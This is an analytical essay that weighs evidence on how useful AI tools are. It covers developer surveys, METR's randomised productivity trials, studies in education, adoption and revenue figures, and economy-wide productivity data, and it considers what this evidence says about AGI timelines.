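Experts in surveys are mostly predicting the future, but software developers can describe what AI tools did for them this week. Developers use the tools more than people in most other professions, so they have seen many successes and failures. Their accounts are good evidence of how well the tools handle particular tasks, but much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive.

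### Heavy use, conditional trust

Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer website for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its latest annual survey of developers. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by a software training company, reports that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool at work. Among people who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them every day, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

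Far fewer developers trust the tools without checking them. Stack Overflow asked how much they trusted AI output in their work, and 14,304 people answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
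| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reported that trust rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% this year, but the two surveys asked different questions. The 87% combines the four answers that express some trust. The 2025 survey asked about the accuracy of AI output, which only about a third of developers trusted, down from 43% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts towards the 87% but could easily have answered no last year. The most popular answer this year, trusting output that is easy to verify, also requires very little trust.

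Developers use AI more than they did in 2023 but view it less favourably. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Over 70% viewed the tools favourably in 2023 and 2024, compared with 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. Pressure from employers may partly explain why use rose anyway. An engineer at Amazon told NPR, in the report carried by WYSU, that managers encouraged staff to use AI even where it had no obvious purpose, and that anyone who didn't become more efficient was assumed to be using it wrongly. Amazon said it does not require employees to use AI.

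The rise from 79% to 83% in 2026 may not be real, because Stack Overflow changed the question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that respondents now tick the kinds of AI tool they use, instead of saying whether they use any. It also says the sample is not random, because Stack Overflow recruits people mainly through its own website, blog and email list. That could leave out some of the heaviest AI users. In the 2026 survey, 64% said they were visiting the site less for simple questions, and developers who have stopped visiting are unlikely to see the survey.

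Developers also report saving time, though less than the boldest claims suggest. *The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (Orosz, 2026) cites data from DX, a company that measures developers' productivity. Developers estimated that they saved an average of about four hours a week, or a tenth of a 40-hour week. In a Danish survey cited by NPR, software engineers estimated a time saving of 6.5%, the highest of the 11 professions surveyed. The average across those professions was 2.5%.

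### Where the tools help and where they fail

Developers seem to get the best results on new projects and small programs, and the worst on large systems that already have many users. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told NPR that experienced programmers can become two to five times as productive on certain tasks. He can now make a quick prototype in five minutes instead of an hour, and mistakes in a prototype hardly matter. Stack Overflow's survey fits this pattern, with 67% using AI to generate code in areas they know well but only 20% using it to deploy, run or repair systems that customers depend on.

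In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport describes a senior engineer in Silicon Valley who changed his mind twice in 2026. In January the engineer wrote that Claude Code had changed his job overnight and could cut a week's work to two days. Months later he reported that features he had built with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. The code looked reasonable but contained bugs that were hard to spot. He had trouble reviewing code he had not written, and it was easy to skip the review when everyone was trying to work faster. He now writes most of his code by hand and uses AI for tests and throwaway scripts.

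Newport hears similar complaints from many others in the industry. But most of the more than 300 developers he surveyed the previous winter had moved from writing code to instructing agents, and his article does not show how many have gone back. He is also a sceptic (another of his essays is titled *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*), so disappointed developers may be more likely to write to him.

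The comments under Newport's article are more mixed, and they help explain why experiences differ. One developer had enjoyed using Claude Code on his own project, but it failed repeatedly on his employer's complicated reinsurance software. His biggest change worked for one case and broke all the others. Another, working mainly on new projects, had AI write, test and review code that was running well and earning money. A third used AI to fix a difficult bug, spent several days reviewing the fix and got it past strict reviewers, but a week later could barely explain to his manager how it worked.

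AI can also save one person time while making work for someone else. *How is AI-assisted coding going for you professionally?* (svara, 2026) asked developers on the forum Hacker News for concrete experiences. One replied that another team had used AI to produce a feature almost instantly, but he had needed more than a week to make it fit the main product. This made him look slow compared with the other team. If a researcher had asked only that team, its members could honestly have reported an enormous gain. The developer also said AI had sped up his personal projects.

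Anonymous comments like these can't show how common each experience is, since people with strong feelings are more likely to post, but they do describe specific failures that researchers can look for. The DX data suggest that results vary between companies too. Laura Tacho, DX's former technology chief, said that some companies using AI had twice as many incidents affecting customers, while others had half as many. She thought AI amplified a company's existing strengths or weaknesses.

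### How three programmers' views changed

Andrej Karpathy, the OpenAI co-founder, is often cited both as a sceptic about AGI and as a convert to coding agents. In February 2025 he coined "vibe coding" for letting AI write software without paying much attention to the code, which he thought was fine for throwaway weekend projects. That October, Patel asked him in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* why he expected to wait ten years.

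Karpathy told Patel that he used agents every day and found them extremely impressive. But he was comparing them with an employee or intern, and by that standard "they just don't work". For example, they could not remember what a user had taught them or use a computer well enough. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult. His estimate of ten years was an intuition formed over about 15 years of seeing how predictions about AI turned out.

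Andrej Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November, but in December agents wrote about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In a post quoted by Code with Andrea (2026), he called the technology a "powerful alien tool" that came without a manual. Later in 2026 he said he had not typed a line of code since December, according to The AI Corner's *Andrej Karpathy*. The change was only partly the reversal that The Decoder describes, because he was already using agents daily when he said they didn't work. Agents can write nearly all of his code under his direction and still be unable to learn a job as an intern would.

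Thomas Ptacek, a developer at the cloud company Fly.io, has defended the tools without making any forecast about AGI. In his June 2025 essay *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, he argued that even if all progress on language models stopped that day, they would remain the second most important development of his career. That argument would hold even if AGI were delayed by 50 years. He made a more modest case to NPR in October, saying that AI had reduced his repetitive work and that he could check its code quickly because he had written the same kind of code many times before.

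Willison disagreed with Karpathy mainly about what "agent" means. He had declared 2025 the year of agents one day before he heard Karpathy say that agents would take a decade. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) realised that Karpathy meant something like an employee, whereas Willison meant a model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. By Willison's definition, agents were already working. He thought highly of the tools but did not predict that they would soon replace programmers.

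Of these three, only Karpathy, in October, clearly linked the usefulness of the tools to the timeline for AGI. He expected a long wait because of the same faults that made agents poor employees. His opinion of the tools improved sharply within two months, but he did not announce a shorter timeline. Ptacek and Willison both praised the tools without relying on a date for AGI.

### Medical researchers and the promise of cures

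Medical researchers also have reason to judge AI tools and AI forecasts separately. In a November 2026 video for investors, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that doctors and a biotech executive disagreed, and that Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years.

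Scientists had already expressed doubts in August, in The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. The reporter's interviewees included people who like AI, such as Eric Topol, a cardiologist who researches its use in healthcare and considers himself a "superfan" of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

Anthropic's founders told investors that its AI can cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". Even if this is true, it would do little to speed up the development of a cure. If a trial follows patients for five years and the report then takes three months to write, writing it instantly would shorten the whole process from 63 months to 60, about 5%. AI might save far more time by finding better drugs to test, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients stayed well.

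Some scientists also doubt the tools themselves. In *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism*, the computational biologist Steven Salzberg objects that nobody had independently verified the predictions in recent papers on AI models trained on DNA, and that the papers offered no insight into human biology. Other laboratories can test these claims about usefulness without settling anything about AGI.

### Which of these judgments deserve trust

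In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions under pressure. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and that the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds.

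A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. The developer can run the program within seconds, see whether the bug is gone, and repeat the process hundreds of times a month. Ardan Labs suggests that clear feedback may also explain why about 75% of developers in the Stack Overflow survey found AI useful for implementing software, but only 35% for communication. However, 46% neither used AI for communication nor planned to, so the lower figure may partly reflect a lack of interest.

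Even within one task, some kinds of feedback arrive much sooner than others. Newport's engineer knew immediately that Claude Code produced working features, but he learned how reliable they were only after months of use and two crashes. Developers get almost no feedback on how much time they save, because they rarely do the same task both with and without AI. This may be why experienced programmers in a trial by METR believed AI would speed them up when it slowed them down by 19%.

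Other influences can distort users' judgments too. Someone who tried an agent in October 2025 and gave up would have missed the improvement that changed Karpathy's habits two months later. Programmers may also dislike a tool because it takes away work they love. Willison (2026) quotes the technologist Ben Werdmuller, who predicts a split between people who mainly want to get a product to users and people who find meaning in the engineering itself. A programmer in the second group might judge the same agent more harshly, or notice faults that the first group is too impatient to look for.

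Forecasts of AGI meet neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, so nobody has learned which signs come shortly before it, and a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check. Karpathy has unusually long experience, but he told Patel that the whole field had suddenly changed direction two or three times during his career, so his fifteen years provide few comparable cases to learn from. His judgment that an agent can now write most of his code therefore deserves much more weight than his feeling that AGI is a decade away.

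One could object that the two judgments are hard to separate. To forecast AGI, we need to know what current systems can't do, and people who use them every day are among the first to find out. Nobody else has had feedback on the arrival of AGI either, so we have no reason under Kahneman and Klein's conditions to prefer an economist's intuition to a programmer's.

That is a good reason to listen to practitioners when they explain what is missing, but it doesn't make their predicted dates reliable. Karpathy's list of faults was more informative than his ten-year estimate because other people could check it as new models appeared. He complained in October 2025 that agents couldn't use computers properly, and within a year OpenAI was selling Astra partly on its ability to use them. His complaint that agents don't keep learning from experience can be checked in the same way.

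Forecasters can also get quick feedback by predicting something measurable in the near future. Ajeya Cotra of METR did this in January 2026 using the group's "time horizon" measure, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The best model then succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person roughly five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a new model had already reached about 12 hours by early March. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, even though she was a specialist predicting less than a year ahead on a measure she knew well.

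## Controlled trials of whether the tools help

A developer who finishes a task in an hour with AI can't know how long it would have taken without it. Comparing tasks done with AI to tasks done by hand doesn't reveal this either, because developers choose when to use the tools. If they give AI the easy tasks and do the hard ones by hand, the AI tasks will be quicker even if the tool contributes nothing. A randomised trial removes that choice by deciding at random which tasks allow AI. Easy and hard tasks then tend to be spread evenly across both groups, so a large difference in time probably comes from the tool.

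The software consultant Shore (2026) explains how a company can run such a trial in *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed*. Shore recommends that developers estimate how long a task will take before they learn whether they may use AI, because people who expect AI to help give lower estimates. Shore also recommends mixing tasks with and without AI over the same period. Firms often improve other things when they introduce AI, such as how closely programmers work with business staff, and a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of those improvements from the effect of AI.

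### METR's 2025 trial

Shore based his design on a trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

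Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including any time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

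The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The simple averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using forecasts the developers made before the coin flip.

The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had reduced it by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Outside experts had predicted even larger reductions, with 34 economists predicting 39% on average and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

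These developers were otherwise fairly good at judging which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They were wrong only about the difference AI made, which they couldn't observe because they did each task just once.

The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and started again by hand.

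Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found some evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help.
- They knew the code very well, which left less for AI to add. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay.

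The trial was too small to show how much any one of these mattered. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards. People may reasonably prefer a tool that makes work easier even if it doesn't save time, but the ease may lead them to think it does.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) reported the results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

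| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means tasks took less time. For the returning developers, 18% less time per task would mean finishing about 22% more tasks in the same hours. Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither result rules out AI having made no difference.

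METR reported the follow-up result as a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, concludes that the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", although it had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts that overstated the improvement by presenting the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

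METR itself called the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. AI cuts one to 2 hours and makes no difference to the other, so the total falls from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the first task, the trial includes only the second and shows no saving.

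METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

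A reanalysis of the follow-up data suggests that developers' expectations of where AI will help contain some information, even though the first trial showed how wrong they can be. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI sped up tasks by 6% overall, but by 12% where developers had predicted a large saving. The withheld tasks, on which developers expected AI to help, would therefore probably have raised METR's estimate. Even the developer who seemed to benefit most had a speedup of only 25%, far less than the twofold or threefold gains that many users report.

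### Measuring AI when few people will work without it

METR has since tried other methods, including an early 2026 survey that asked 349 technical workers separately about speed and value (METR, 2026). Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. The two can differ because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise skip. For example, a researcher might spend ten minutes building an interactive chart that would have taken a day by hand and wasn't worth a day's work.

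These figures may still be too high. METR's staff, who know the results of the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked at the public work of two people who had reported at least tenfold gains in value, and was confident that both had exaggerated. But we can't correct other surveys by subtracting the 2025 trial's gap of about 40 percentage points between perceived and measured effects. METR knows of no other study that has compared the two for the same people on the same measure.

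The METR researcher Kwa (2026) instead used a standard economic model, Cobb-Douglas. In this model, if AI multiplies the amount of code a researcher produces by M, their total output rises by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of their time they used to spend coding. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, M falls to about 4.4 and the factor to about 2.1.

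Kwa's best guess was about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree. The model assumes researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work. The 2025 trial is a reason to doubt that, since the developers in it kept choosing AI while it was slowing them down.

METR's newest experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which should make it easier to recruit people who are enthusiastic about it. But the pilot only compares the two models with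 each other, on a single task, so it doesn't measure how much either improves on working by hand.

### Other workers and other tasks

Most earlier trials with programmers found that AI helped. In an experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, built a simple web server in 56% less time. A trial at Google found that AI cut the time spent on a different set task by 21%. The largest study covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company. Those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, according to the summary in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

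Becker and colleagues point out weaknesses in this evidence. A simple web server is unlike most professional programming, and AI models have probably seen many examples of one in training. The study of 4,867 developers used real work, but it measured output by the number of changes they submitted. A developer can raise that number by splitting a large change into several small ones, so METR had developers define their tasks before the coin flip.

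All three studies used tools from before 2025, and Copilot ran on models weaker than GPT-4. Yet Copilot saved much more time on the web server task than the agents of late 2025 did in METR's follow-up. The choice of task, and of who does it, can evidently affect the results more than several years of progress in AI.

The gains also seem to depend on experience. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that in the study of 4,867 developers, the gains went mostly to juniors, while senior developers who knew their code had little or no measurable speedup. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a similar pattern in customer support. Agents with an AI assistant that suggested replies resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, but the most experienced agents gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. The company gave agents the assistant at different times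 but not at random, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than evidence from a randomized trial.

This pattern may not apply to every kind of project. METR's newer recruits included people working on smaller and less mature projects, where we would expect AI to help more. Yet their estimated time saving was smaller than the returning developers'. The confidence intervals are too wide, and the selection effects too strong, to tell whether this difference is real.

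### Does AI help students learn?

In education, a trial that tests students only while they use AI can make the tools look successful, even though a student who hands in a better essay may have learned nothing from writing it. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review of more than 800 papers, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but results were mixed when researchers tested them without it.

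The evidence for teachers was more encouraging. Those who used AI to prepare lessons spent less time planning, and their lessons were no worse. AI feedback also helped human tutors teach better, particularly less experienced or lower-rated tutors.

The Stanford group updated its review in November. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) covers 52 causal papers, including five new studies of students in American schools. The earlier review had found no such studies. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that some uses of AI looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats. The Stanford researchers warn against generalising the findings to all American schools.

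Weaker research reports much more positive results. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of papers that combine the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 reported benefits, but the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Combining studies can't correct a bias that most of them share. If most of them tested students who still had access to AI, for example, the combined result would be poor evidence of what those students had learned.

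### How both sides misused the 2025 result

METR's 2025 trial became popular with people who doubt that AI is useful, and Fortune presented it as a challenge to the claim that AI makes workplaces more efficient. But the trial covered 16 experts working on code they knew very well. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding from it that AI doesn't speed up most developers, or that it won't help these ones in future. They thought their result was consistent with large gains on small new projects.

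The trial had only 16 developers, but it compared each one's work with and without AI over many tasks, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Enthusiasts dismissed it as too small, or blamed developers who didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest. Developers seemed to become faster with AI after more than 50 hours of using Cursor, but there were too few tasks by developers with that much experience to be sure.

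A much better objection today is that the trial tested models from early 2025, which Anthropic has replaced several times, so a company can no longer use the 19% figure to predict its own results. Trials of AI will often have this problem, because companies release new models faster than researchers can run and publish a trial. The finding about perception may stay true for longer, since even with better models, people can't see how long a task would have taken without them.

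Even an up-to-date trial measures one tool's effect on some people at one time, and it can miss effects on the rest of the organisation. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive at coding, but the gains did not fully carry over into finished software because colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back.

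Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found that studies of coding assistants used 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, with a typical study using only five. They conclude that the assistants can support productivity, but the evidence does not yet allow a simple answer for every setting.

These trials are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Evidence about AI research itself is more relevant, because tools that speed it up could bring AGI closer. METR examined this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using company data, surveys and interviews instead of a randomised trial. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about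 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. If it is right, it is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the earlier pace implied, but the date still depends on how much progress remains to be made.

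## Adoption, revenue and productivity figures

Surveys, company accounts and national statistics cover far more people than controlled trials do, and they are usually more up to date. They show that AI use is spreading quickly and customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year for AI products. So far, though, economists have found little effect on economic output.

### How many people and businesses use AI

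A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17–20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. Comparisons with earlier years are misleading because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025, as the Federal Reserve (2026) points out. The Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks whether it uses AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements could have answered no before the change and yes after it.

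The share also depends on whether a survey counts firms or people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives more weight to firms with more employees, which nearly doubles the figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey that asked individuals whether they used generative AI for work. The most recent figures in the table come from Gallup, which asks employees how often they use AI in their jobs.

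| Who counts as a user in the US | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Individuals who use generative AI for work | About 41% | November 2025 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week | 32% | August 2026 |
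| Employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | August 2026 |

Most American employees use AI at work, but only one in six uses it daily. These figures don't measure whether the work got better or faster.

OpenAI announced at its developer conference in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. This is strong evidence that people find its products worth using, but the total doesn't separate work from leisure, and it counts someone who asks for one recipe the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

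### Why adoption can overstate usefulness

A company that buys AI because it is afraid of falling behind its rivals may have only a vague idea of what it wants the tool to do. According to TechInformed, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries.

Employees may also use AI because their managers want them to. In a survey of Danish workers for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that about 47% used chatbots when their employer did not encourage it, compared with 83% when the employer did. At least some of the extra use seems useful, because encouraged workers also reported greater benefits, perhaps thanks to training and better tools from their employers.

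AI is also cheap to try. A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year. If an employee's time costs the company $50 an hour, the subscription pays for itself once it saves five hours a year. A manager may renew it expecting only a tiny benefit, or because they forgot to cancel it.

Surveys of firms can also miss useful work, since some employees use their own AI accounts without telling anyone. Adoption figures are therefore better for measuring how widely AI is used than how much it helps.

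### What customers pay

Revenue is better evidence of usefulness, because customers tend to stop paying for products that don't help them. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged from two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so it can be well above what a growing company has earned in the past twelve months.

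In September many news outlets had put the figure at $70 billion. Axios reported in October that the higher number counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and the cloud company passes on $60. Counting the sale in full gives $100 of revenue, while the other method gives $60 for the same sale. A fair comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic requires using the same method for both.

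Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year in the spring, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. The February figure is therefore now far out of date.

OpenAI is also losing money. The Next Web reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. Some of that money pays for research and training future models, so the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI sells each answer for less than it costs to produce. But investors are covering part of the company's costs, and some customers might leave if prices rose to cover all of them.

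Revenue can also understate the benefits. Many people use the free version of ChatGPT, and RAND notes that gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, largely leaves out the value of free digital services to consumers.

### Company results and the 95% claim

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. This is disappointing for companies that bought AI to make money, but profit is a narrow measure. If law firms all use AI to draft contracts faster and cut their prices to compete, clients pay less and the firms' profits may not change. Many companies also don't track how a single tool affects their accounts.

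A much more famous figure, that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. The report claimed that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. NANDA's researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. These samples were not random, and leaders who attend conferences may differ from other managers.

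The remaining 5% are organisations that had successfully put a custom or task-specific AI tool into use. According to the NANDA report, 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production. So 5 out of 20, or 25%, of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The other 80% never reached a pilot, so they can't be counted as failed pilots. Many more organisations, nearly 40%, reported deploying general-purpose chatbots.

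NANDA counted a tool as successful only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved every employee half an hour a week would not count if nobody had noticed or measured the effect. The researchers warned that their figures were only "directionally accurate" because they relied on interviews instead of official company reports.

The number spread after Fortune reported on 18 August 2025 that 95% of generative AI pilots were "failing", treating the lack of a measured return as failure. Technology shares fell the next day, with Nvidia losing about 3.5%, and commentators partly blamed the report. Sceptics have quoted the figure ever since. But NANDA found that employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is useless. NANDA had an interest in the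 subject, since it develops infrastructure for AI agents and its report recommended agents that remember and learn.

### What Danish pay records show

Humlum and Vestergaard's study is much stronger because it uses official records of pay and hours rather than managers' opinions of whether AI had been worthwhile. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that seemed especially suited to chatbots, including software development, teaching and journalism. They then linked the answers to the records and compared how pay and hours had changed for workers who adopted chatbots and those who did not.

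Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the economists ruled out average effects larger than 1%. A later version of the paper found no effect two years after chatbots arrived, though it ruled out only effects larger than 2%.

Small time savings help explain this. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time on average, and only 3–7% of the productivity gains reached their pay. Even at the top of that range, earnings would rise by about 0.2% (3% × 7%), too little for the study to detect.

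This is good evidence that early chatbots did not transform Danish workers' pay or hours. It is weaker evidence about usefulness, because an employee who finishes a report early may spend the extra time on better work or a longer break, and neither would appear in pay records. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents changed the way many programmers work.

### AI's effect on the US economy

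American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That was at the low end of the range for the past two years. It was above the 1.6% annual average since 2007 but below the 2.3% average from 1947 to 2007, according to figures from ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute. The measure reflects everything that affects productivity, so it can't show how much AI contributed.

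*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effects on productivity growth appear small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. The economists finished most of the analysis in June, so it may miss some effects of newer agents.

AI has had a clearer effect through spending on data centres, but even that is easy to exaggerate. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4% of GDP (Fortune, 2025). He warned that the economy would probably still have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries.

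Using the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy, Furman (2026) has since estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was only about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the construction boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of that. When an American company buys a foreign-made computer, the purchase counts as investment, but statisticians subtract the same amount as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP.

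The boom in AI shares also made Americans richer and encouraged them to spend. Including that effect doubles the total to about 0.6% of GDP. In *What If?*, Furman cautions that the Fed's model tends to produce small responses and may understate effects.

In that 0.6%, Furman counted only the extra demand from building data centres and from rising share prices. That demand would have been the same if the data centres had stood idle, so the figure doesn't measure whether AI is useful. He left out any productivity gains from AI, and he calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

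### Why useful tools may not show up yet

Slow adoption is one reason AI's effect can be hard to see in economy-wide productivity figures. Suppose AI saves daily users 10% of their working time and does nothing for anyone else. If daily users make up 16% of employees, the saving is 1.6% of all working hours. Spread over four years, that would add only about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which economists could easily mistake for normal variation.

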